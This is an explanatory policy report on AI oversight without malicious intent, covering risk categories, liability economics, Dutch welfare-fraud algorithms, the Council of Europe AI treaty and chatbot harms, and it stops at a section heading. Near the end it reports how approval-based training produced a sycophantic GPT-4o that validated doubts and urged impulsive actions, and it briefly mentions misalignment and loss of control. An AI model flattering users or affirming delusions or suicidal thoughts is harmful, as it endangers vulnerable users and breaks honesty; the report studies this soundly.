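# Does AI need oversight when nobody intends harm?

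## The question and the terms of the dispute

Regulatory oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means duties that a public body enforces on the people who build or use AI systems, such as testing a system before release, opening it to an audit, reporting incidents and switching it off when told to. A company's voluntary commitments do not count as oversight, however detailed they are. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legally required.

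Hardly anyone disputes that the law should stop people who set out to do harm with AI. It is harder to settle whether AI needs oversight of its own when every developer and nearly every user means well. One side says it does, because systems can behave in ways their makers did not foresee, strangers can misuse a well-meant product, and competition can push decent people into risks that none of them would choose alone. The other side says that AI is a tool, that human rights, general law and moral judgement already constrain the people who use it, and that the danger is not grave enough to justify more. Each side makes several claims, and much of the dispute comes from people who refute one of them and assume that the others fail too.

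### Accident, misuse and structural risk

The vocabulary of the debate came from AI researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for technical work, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine learning systems. Within a few years, people commonly sorted all AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) kept both terms but argued that the two categories did not cover every risk.

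Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in a way its makers and users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits someone. Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm against its developer's wishes, as when a fraudster clones a familiar voice to extract a bank password. Structural risk is the risk that AI changes incentives or competition in ways that lead to harm, even though no single actor makes a mistake or intends harm. For example, if AI makes personal data cheaper to collect and easier to sell, every shop and app has a reason to collect more of it, and people lose privacy even though all the software works as designed.

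Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own example is the outbreak of war in 1914. On one well-known reading, which historians still dispute, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, and they did not malfunction. A more careful engineer might have prevented the car crash, and a thwarted or reformed fraudster would not have emptied the account, but where the risk is structural, a change in one person's behaviour leaves the level of danger roughly the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

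*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), uses a similar test. It defines structural risks as harms that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. Its strategy concentrates on misuse and on misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent), partly because structural risks often require new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. This admission from a leading developer counts in favour of some outside institution, but it does not show that the institution has to be a regulator.

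The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, uses a similar scheme, dividing the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society and the economy. The report examines two of these, disruption of the labour market and loss of human autonomy, such as the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it. Malicious use closely matches "misuse" in the older scheme, and malfunctions match "accidents" fairly closely. "Systemic" and "structural" differ more, because "systemic" refers to how widely AI has spread and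 "structural" to how it affects incentives. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

The categories in these schemes overlap. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The death was an accident in the sense that nobody wanted it, but market competition and the engineers' career concerns contributed to it. *Clarifications about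 structural risk from AI*, a later commentary, treats structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. It is more useful for a regulator to ask how much different incentives would have reduced a given risk.

### No malice and no fault

The Uber case also raises the question of blame. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, which is about existential risk ("x-risk"), the possibility that AI destroys humanity or its prospects, Krueger (2023) argues that the word "accident" excuses the people who build the technology. It suggests an unforeseeable mishap, but he expects reckless and negligent deployment of systems whose dangers were plain. He finds "misuse" no better, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will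 accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He regards this as the default, without regulation, for any technology that can seriously harm third parties. He objects mainly to treating the two words as the only options.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that when a company puts a product on the market, "accident" sounds to him more like an accusation. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" is the word that suggests nobody in particular was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes added that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Krueger granted that Shah had a point but still worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers need only be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push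 them to be less careful.

Both men are right about how some people use the word "accident". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as failures that happen despite developers "having good intentions and following reasonable safety practices", which is the sense Krueger objects to. One of its examples, the space shuttle Challenger, fits this definition badly, because the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching in the cold. In the rest of this report, "accident" means only that the harm was unintended, whether or not anyone was to blame.

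The law has long distinguished between acting without malice and acting without fault. A reader's comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* ranks the legal categories from most to least culpable: intent; oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect of something else the person wanted; recklessness, where the person knew there was a chance of harm; negligence, where the person should have known; and accident in the narrow sense, where nobody could have expected the person to know. "No malice" rules out only the first category, while "no fault" rules out all but the last. Engineers who disable a brake to look good have no malice, but it would be very odd to say that they have no fault.

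The law can hold people responsible for harm that nobody intended. Many criminal offences require proof of mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or knowledge, but negligence liability, which obliges a careless person to pay for the damage, requires no bad intention. Anyone who argues that AI needs a regulator because nobody intends the harm must therefore also show either that nobody was at fault or that negligence law does not work on those who were.

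*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI developers may do great harm without being at fault in any ordinary sense. They may drift toward failure "not through negligence or malice" but through organisational habits like those that preceded earlier technological disasters. A laboratory could complete every safety review on its list and still drift, because the drift happens through the reviews themselves. The argument rests on an analogy with three historical disasters, which shows how such drift could happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

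### Three claims against new oversight

The case against new oversight contains three logically independent claims, and few people hold all three. The first is that AI is a tool, so every harm traces back to a person. The second is that rights, general law and conscience govern that person's conduct. The third is that the threat is not serious.

Jovan Kurbalija, who directs DiploFoundation and heads the Geneva Internet Platform, holds two of them. In his CircleID essay *Rethinking AI Regulation*, under the heading "Law Governs Humans, Not Tools," he argues that law regulates relations among people and the bodies they create, and that AI is neither. If a self-driving car malfunctions, the manufacturer is already liable under product liability law. Societies adapted property and contract law to the horse in the nineteenth century, and later applied existing law to the internet.

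Even if the tool claim is entirely true, AI may still need oversight, because oversight also applies to people. A duty to test a model falls on the company that makes it, just as a duty to test a medicine falls on the drug company. Tracing a harm to a person also does not show that the person did wrong, or that acting differently would have helped. In a structural case, the harm traces back to hundreds of people who each behaved reasonably. The tool claim therefore settles who should carry the duties, but not whether there should be new ones.

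The argument therefore depends on the claim that existing law is enough. Kurbalija tests this claim layer by layer. Environmental law and export controls cover the hardware, data protection and intellectual property law cover the data, and contract, tort, labour and criminal law cover the uses. He names no existing law for the layer of algorithms and capabilities. He observes only that regulators' early focus on measures such as computing power has become outdated since the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that powerful AI does not always need so much of it. This is a gap in his survey, because worries about how very capable models behave belong to this layer. He wants to amend general law as well as use it. He asks legislators to revise Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, which in his view now shields companies from liability for deepfakes, harassment and fraud carried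 out with AI, and he wants transparency enforced.

Other versions of the claim rest on human rights or on the conscience of the official or engineer directly involved. Another comes from economics. Schwartzstein and Shleifer report that, under standard law-and-economics arguments, a benevolent government would not regulate very often if courts enforced contracts and decided injury claims.

Fewer people argue outright that the threat is not serious. Kurbalija does not argue this in his essay. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for the thesis that AI is a "normal technology", come closer, but a threat can be serious without being exceptional, and Bengio and colleagues list both men as contributors. A person may think the danger is grave but existing law is adequate, or that the law has many gaps but the likely harm is too small to justify a new agency.

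### When liability is not enough

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the general form of this disagreement long before anyone applied it to AI. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it occurs, and ex ante regulation means rules that apply before any harm occurs.

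The strongest argument for leaving the matter to existing law is that liability can lead a firm to take the right amount of care without good intentions or inspections. Suppose a firm spends x on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm pays h whenever it causes the accident, careless or not, so its own expected cost is also x + p(x)h and it chooses that same level of care. Under negligence liability, the firm pays only if it fell short of a standard of due care. If the courts set that standard correctly, meeting it is the cheapest thing the firm can do, so the level of care is again the same. Shavell (2008) points out in *liability for accidents* that a court applying strict liability need only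 observe the harm.

The result depends on conditions that may fail. The firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, notes that the harm a party can do is frequently large relative to its assets, even if the party is a large firm. The firm may also escape suit, because victims cannot trace the harm to its source or because the harm is spread so thinly that no one victim finds it worth going to court. If q is the chance of a suit and y is the firm's assets, the firm minimises x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller) instead of x + p(x)h, and so takes too little care. Finally, a firm that underestimates the danger will take too little care however large the damages it faces, and a rule can correct the mistake if the public authority understands the risk better than the firm does.

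An invented example shows the size of the effect. A firm worth $10bn runs an AI system that has a 1% chance of causing $100bn of harm. A $0.3bn precaution would cut that chance to 0.1%. In this example, the victims are certain to sue and liability is strict.

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $100bn | $10bn |
| Expected loss without the precaution (1%) | $1bn | $0.1bn |
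| Expected loss with the precaution (0.1%) | $0.1bn | $0.01bn |
| Reduction in expected loss | $0.9bn | $0.09bn |
| Cost of the precaution | $0.3bn | $0.3bn |
| Net result of taking it | gain of $0.6bn | loss of $0.21bn |

The precaution reduces society's expected loss by three times what it costs. It reduces the firm's expected payment by less than a third of its cost, because bankruptcy caps what the firm can lose. A firm that weighs only its own costs therefore declines the precaution, even though nobody there wishes anyone harm. The firm would need assets of about $33bn before the precaution paid for itself. A negligence rule changes little. A firm that took the precaution would then owe nothing after a disaster, but this raises its saving only from $0.09bn to $0.1bn. Larger awards do not help either. Courts can in principle raise damages to make up for injurers who escape suit, doubling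 them if half escape, but a firm with $10bn loses the same amount whether it owes $100bn or $200bn.

There are remedies short of a safety regulator. Shavell lists minimum asset requirements, liability for another party with some control over the injurer, and criminal liability, for which the mens rea requirement tends to be an obstacle. *addressing catastrophic risks* proposes strengthening the financial incentives that liability creates and shifting much of the responsibility for safety from government regulators to the parties themselves. That might work for AI. But a rule requiring a firm to hold $100bn in assets or insurance before it may run a system would itself apply before any harm has occurred.

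The example also favours regulation by assuming that somebody knows the figures. Nobody has measured them for the gravest AI risks. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that developers have reasons to withhold what they know. If developers are better informed than the regulator, Shavell's analysis favours liability on that point, since it leaves decisions about care to those who understand the risk. A regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them. Suppose that three harmless firms look just like the dangerous one and the rule obliges all four to take the precaution. The total cost is now $1.2bn and the benefit is still $0.9bn, so society would have done better without the rule. This ignorance is a stronger objection to rules that prescribe particular precautions than to duties to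 test and to report incidents, which are a way of finding out the figures.

Administrative costs also count against regulation. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system consumes a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, but those costs arise only when something has gone wrong. Inspectors must be paid every year. Shavell (2012) shows in a simple model that this difference gives the negligence rule a built-in advantage in enforcement cost. In the invented example, oversight of the dangerous firm is worthwhile only if it costs less than $0.6bn beyond the precaution itself, including the cost of delayed products.

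In Shavell's 1983 model, using liability and regulation together is better than using either alone when the threat of liability is weakened but still has some force. The regulatory standard can then usually be lower than it would be without liability, because the firms that pose larger risks have a reason to exceed it. Liability adds nothing to regulation only when the firm can pay for a very small part of the harm or will almost never be sued. Schwartzstein and Shleifer add that an innovative firm might welcome some regulation. If complying with a safety standard protects the firm from lawsuits, it can go ahead with work that is worth more to society than to the firm and that fear of litigation might otherwise have stopped.

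### Four questions for every case

Most of this dispute cannot be settled in general, because the answer depends on facts that differ between a benefits office, a chatbot company and a laboratory with a dangerous model. The same four questions apply to all three.

1. Did anyone intend the harm? If not, was anyone reckless or negligent, or was there no fault at all?
2. How serious was the harm, or how serious could it be, and could those responsible pay for it?
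3. Did existing law or somebody's conscience reach it, and did that happen in time to prevent the harm or only afterwards?
4. Would oversight have helped at an acceptable cost, given what a regulator could have known at the time?

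## Dutch welfare-fraud algorithms and the claim that human rights suffice

The human rights approach means governing AI by the rights people already hold and the duties those rights place on states and companies. Its supporters have a stronger argument than people who say only that AI is a tool, because they can point to binding law, working courts and a method for deciding hard cases. The Netherlands is a good test of that argument because Dutch public bodies were bound by the European Convention on Human Rights throughout the roughly two decades they spent building software to find benefit fraud. As far as anyone has shown, the officials wanted to catch cheats and did not want to hurt innocent people.

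### The case for relying on rights

*AI governance and human rights* (Jones, 2023), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, starts with the confusion that AI ethics guidelines have caused. One inventory lists more than 165 sets of them, which differ in substance and vocabulary, so companies cannot tell what they must do and the public cannot tell what to expect. Human rights law is more settled, since every state has joined at least some of the main treaties, and courts and UN bodies have spent more than 70 years working out what they mean. In many countries people can also use it to challenge the government in court and get a binding ruling, whereas no court awards a remedy for breach of an ethics code.

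Human rights also apply regardless of the technology involved. The right to private life protects people from intrusion by an official or a database. The European Court of Human Rights treats the Convention as a "living instrument" and has recently devised new tests for the bulk interception of online communications. *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights* similarly says that, for most proposed new rights, judges can usually stretch an old right to fit, as they did when they extended the secrecy of letters to online messages. But even in that case, reinterpretation needed support from a separate treaty on data protection.

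Jones uses the proportionality test to answer the common objection that rights are too vague to guide an engineer. Most rights are not absolute, so a court asks whether the state interfered with the right, whether the law allowed the interference, and whether it was necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to that aim. On her reading, human rights law permits facial recognition for good reasons of safety or security, but only with proper limits. The test does not depend on what officials meant to do, so it can also apply to harm that nobody intended.

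The argument is weaker for companies, because human rights treaties primarily bind states. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give companies a "responsibility" to respect rights and to check how their activities affect people. Jones admits that companies have only a patchy understanding of this responsibility. The principles are not law, so a company that ignores them can be taken to court only if a national rule requires the same thing.

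In *AI: we may not need a new human right*, an article published by Brunel University, the academic lawyers Abrusci and Mackenzie-Gray Scott oppose creating a human right against automated decisions. They argue that negotiating a new right takes time and money, that lawyers may need decades to understand it, and that data protection, non-discrimination and human rights law already cover the harm. A longer version of the argument, *Automated Decision-Making and the Challenge of Implementing Existing Laws* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), adds that the technology may have changed by the time a new law takes effect, and that complicated rules tend to hurt small firms and help large ones.

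Jones and the two lawyers all support oversight of AI. Jones calls human rights "necessary but not sufficient" and says that governments must not let companies develop AI in a regulatory vacuum. Abrusci and Mackenzie-Gray Scott want the law to require impact assessments, human supervision and complaints procedures, all overseen by a competent and properly funded body. They doubt that voluntary commitments by companies can replace these requirements. They object to writing new rights when nobody is enforcing the old ones, and citing them as opponents of regulation misrepresents their position.

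Neither of them makes the stronger claim that existing rights, together with existing courts and the consciences of officials, would have been enough, but opponents of new oversight need that claim.

### SyRI

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (system risk indication), to search for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. According to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), a group of public bodies, such as a city council, the tax administration and the agency that pays unemployment benefit, asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI for a particular project. The participants handed over their files. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, fines, property, housing and civic integration.

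A government bureau replaced the names with codes and linked the files. A risk model then gave points for each suspicious indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged anyone whose total passed a cut-off as a potential hit. The government gave only a few examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that had risen sharply within a year, or several lock-up garages and a string of newly registered vehicles. Analysts at the labour inspectorate decrypted the data, removed the hits they thought were false and sent out "risk reports" on the remaining people, marking them as worth investigating. A report could stay on a register for two years, and no rule required anyone to tell the person about it.

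Several civil society groups sued the state in March 2018, and the largest trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private and family life. But the court accepted that benefit fraud was a serious problem and that linking government files could be a legitimate response. It also refused to call SyRI a dragnet that gathered data at random.

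The law failed on proportionality. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, or see whether anyone had validated the indicators. They also could not rule out that the model connected fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. The state had used SyRI only in "problem districts", which strengthened this concern. No independent party reviewed a project before it began. A national steering group gave non-binding advice, and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

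The court found that outsiders could not tell whether SyRI discriminated, and that the law lacked the safeguards to make up for this. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The judges worried about discriminatory effects, intended or not. This is the human rights approach at its best, because a negligence claimant would have had to point to an injury and a careless act. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty and human rights, called the ruling one of the first times that a court anywhere had stopped a welfare authority's use of such technology, according to Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020).

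The ruling came late, though. SyRI had been authorised by statute since January 2014, so the offending law stood for six years, and the practice began earlier. In 2005 a project compared household water consumption with the declared living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities, and the data protection authority criticised it. Between 2008 and 2014, officials used SyRI or its precursors in 22 neighbourhood and fraud projects. Five more projects followed from 2015, and DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) lists four local authorities among the users.

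In 2014 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, observed that it was hard to think of any personal data that SyRI's list did not cover. Its advice did not prevent the law. The Hague District Court made almost the same observation in 2020, but it could act only once somebody brought a case.

The remedy was also modest. The court declared the claims of two individuals inadmissible, so only organisations won. It declined to order the state to disclose its old risk models or destroy the data, and awarded €3,250.51 in costs. The judgment prevented further wrongful flagging under that law, but gave nothing directly to people SyRI had already wrongly flagged.

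The judges' complaints also describe fairly well what a regulator should do. They criticized the lack of a comprehensive, independent review before the data processing began, and they asked why the state had not carried out a privacy impact assessment for each project. Human rights law required more oversight in this case, so it is a poor basis for arguing that less is needed.

### The childcare benefits scandal

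The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021.

Dutch parents receive a childcare allowance in advance, and the tax administration's benefits office checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the office used a risk classification model that scored each application for the likelihood that something was wrong. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch Data Protection Authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

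Most of the families' financial ruin came from how the benefits office treated them after the algorithm had flagged them, which short accounts of the scandal tend to leave out. The algorithm selected people for a check but had no influence on what they then owed. The benefits office read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs lost the entire allowance for the year and had to repay it, which often came to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading for years. Officials also marked many parents as guilty of "intent or gross negligence", which shut them out of the ordinary repayment plans.

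Officials also generated much of the suspicion themselves. In the affair that first brought the practice to light, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency and stopped the allowances of the families who used it. Those families would have lost their money even without a model. Under a milder repayment rule, a wrongly flagged parent would have faced an unpleasant check and perhaps a small correction. The model did steer scrutiny towards people without Dutch citizenship, across the whole country and where they could not see it. That was a serious wrong, but it is unsafe to attribute all 35,000 cases to it.

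The case is also a harder test of moral judgement than SyRI. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the benefits office, wrote a memo about the childminding agency. She correctly concluded that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and the public learned of it only in 2020.

| Date | Who responded | What they did |
|---|---|---|
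| March 2017 | Legal adviser in the benefits office | Advised compensation in an internal memo |
| August 2017 | National Ombudsman | Published a critical report and recommended compensation |
| From 2018 | Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, with a few members of parliament | Exposed the practice and pressed ministers for documents |
| October 2019 | Highest administrative court | Abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law |
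| July 2020 | Data Protection Authority | Found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory |
| December 2020 | Parliamentary committee of inquiry | Reported an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, parliament and judges |
| January 2021 | Government | Resigned |
| December 2021 | Data Protection Authority | Fined the tax administration €2.75 million |

This sequence of events complicates both sides' arguments. Parents could go to court, and many did. But a parent who appealed was contesting her own repayment, under a rule that the judges then accepted, and she could not see how the model had scored her. It took reporters and persistent politicians to turn thousands of separate disputes into one scandal. The highest administrative court was part of the problem until October 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that the courts would have caught it unaided.

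Yet the Netherlands also had a regulator with a legal mandate over this kind of data, and its finding came more than three years after Palmen's memo. A regulator's legal powers don't protect people if it investigates too late. The authority did, however, investigate the nationality data itself, which individual appeals about repayment had not led to.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam knew this history when it began designing Smart Check in 2019, a model meant to pick out welfare applications for investigation more accurately and with less bias than the city's caseworkers did. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. More than half of their investigations found no evidence of wrongdoing. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

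Smart Check's design closely followed the usual advice on responsible AI. It used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions can be traced to particular inputs. It drew on 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved it.

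The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to the experiment. Its objections persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone through an algorithm was "disproportionate". The judges had applied the same proportionality test to SyRI, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

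In a trial with no consequences for applicants, the first model was biased. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for it:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
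| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, where flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Nobody could have satisfied all four, however good their intentions. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, with 60 faulty applications in the first and 40 in the second, and a model catches 70% of the faulty applications and wrongly flags 30% of the sound ones in each group. It makes 42 correct flags and 12 wrong ones in the first group, and 28 correct and 18 wrong in the second. The error rates are identical, yet 22% of the flags are wrong in the first group and 39% in the second. Whenever the share of faulty applications differs between groups and the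 model wrongly flags anyone, it must fail at least one measure of fairness.

Jones's claim that human rights are relatively clear looks weakest here. A data scientist cannot work out from a right to equal treatment which row of the table to equalise. Lighthouse Reports notes that a gap in the last row could itself violate norms of equal treatment, so a city might remove one kind of discrimination and create another. A court could eventually settle the matter, but the developers needed an answer before they built the model.

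To correct the bias, the team reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost vanished, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The disadvantage of full-time parents also grew, though nobody had been trying to affect them.

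From June to August 2023 the city ran the corrected model on all incoming applications, with real consequences for applicants. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. Part of the reason was probably that the threshold for flagging was too low, since more than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. The city shelved the project in late November 2023.

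Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only totals. It also could not reproduce all of its own earlier results. But its willingness to publish an embarrassing outcome is some reason to trust its figures.

Good intentions had more effect in Amsterdam than anywhere else in the Dutch cases, and the reason seems to be how the city organised its pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city wanted to find out whether the system would work and had not decided beforehand that it must. Staff measured wrongful flags by group, and a bad result could end the project, whereas Palmen's colleagues had a written opinion that they could ignore. Amsterdam's example therefore supports a duty to test more than it supports trust in good people. It also shows that approval before launch is worth little on its own, since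 three reviewers passed a model that then failed in live use.

### Speed, detection and harms without a victim

The rights in the European Convention were flexible enough for these cases, but they fell short in uncovering discrimination. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam and Leiden had earlier used a "Fraud Scorecard", which dated back more than 20 years and counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. The Convention bound both countries, but a right not to suffer discrimination helps very little if the authority has not checked for it and the applicant has no way to check.

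Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Nobody had intended this, and the city might never have discovered it if it had not needed a baseline for its algorithm. Refusing to use AI would have left that bias in place and unmeasured, which counts against a ban.

Statistical harm is also hard to bring to court. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 of every 1,000 men and 122 of every 1,000 women. If it had wrongly flagged women at the same rate as men, about 22 of those women would have been spared, but no one can say which 22. Each of the 122 can complain that she was wrongly flagged, and the city can reply that every system makes mistakes. The disparity appears only when someone compares the groups, which requires data on both. Collective lawsuits partly solve this, as the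 organisations in the SyRI case showed, but they depend on a group with money, lawyers and a reason to be suspicious.

Much of this would have fallen under a modest duty to test the system by group before and during use, report the results to a body that did not build it, and stop using it if the results are bad. Amsterdam spent years and a good deal of money on a model it never kept, so the Dutch cases don't show that such a duty is cheap. They do suggest it would have cost less than the childcare scandal, provided it also covered the rules officials followed when acting on the results. Those rules could make a parent repay a year's allowance over one missing receipt, even if the risk score was perfectly fair.

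### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, which created the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the European Union, has tried to turn the human rights approach into specific duties for AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

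The treaty requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. They must provide remedies for people whose rights it violates, including enough information to contest a decision. They must also have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, and an effective oversight mechanism. Several of these requirements address the complaints about SyRI almost point by point. Those who drafted the leading human rights treaty on AI evidently did not think that older human rights made assessment and oversight unnecessary.

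The treaty has large gaps. It does not cover national defence, governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and most research on systems not yet in use is exempt. It requires states to adopt suitable measures but creates no new court where a person could complain. A claimant like those in the SyRI case would still have to rely on the older Convention or on national law.

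The treaty's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but more loosely to other companies. For those companies, a government must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, but it may do so either by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten* includes declarations of both kinds. The European Union will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures, without specifying them in its declaration.

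By mid-June 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, but signing commits a government to little until it ratifies. By 1 September the Dutch database had recorded only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the Union is not one. Once it has them, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more governments had ratified on 2 September, the treaty could not have bound anyone before 1 January 2027.

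## Chatbots and suicide: whether ordinary liability law is enough

Human rights treaties bind companies only loosely, so a family that blames a chatbot for a death has to rely mainly on ordinary liability law. Many American families have sued. No one has shown that the companies meant to hurt their users. Any harm their products cause comes through conversation, which makes it difficult to prove the harm and apply the law.

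### How approval turns into agreement

A chatbot's developers shape its replies through training but do not write them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. A model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with a set of "reward signals", and training makes higher-rated responses more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it.

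Users often like to hear that they are right, so a model trained on their approval tends to agree with them, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. The result is usually no worse than flattery. But someone who believes that strangers are spying on him may prefer a reply that confirms it, and someone who is thinking of suicide may prefer a reply that treats the idea as reasonable. Training on approval can lead a model to give such replies even if nobody at the company wants it to.

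Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and an agreeable reply 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest reply 0.5 and the agreeable one 0.9. If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the agreeable one 0.6 + 0.3w. Training therefore favours the agreeable reply once w exceeds one third.

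Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

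OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests specifically measured it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In a small trial, ordinary users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users had responded well. The company has since called this "the wrong call". OpenAI acted without malice but was arguably still at fault, because it knew of the risk, had not measured it and gave too little weight to the testers' concerns.

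This episode is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it does not show that sycophancy has killed anyone. The update lasted only a few days, and Adam Raine, the teenager in the best-known case against OpenAI, died two weeks before its release.

### 1.2 million people a week

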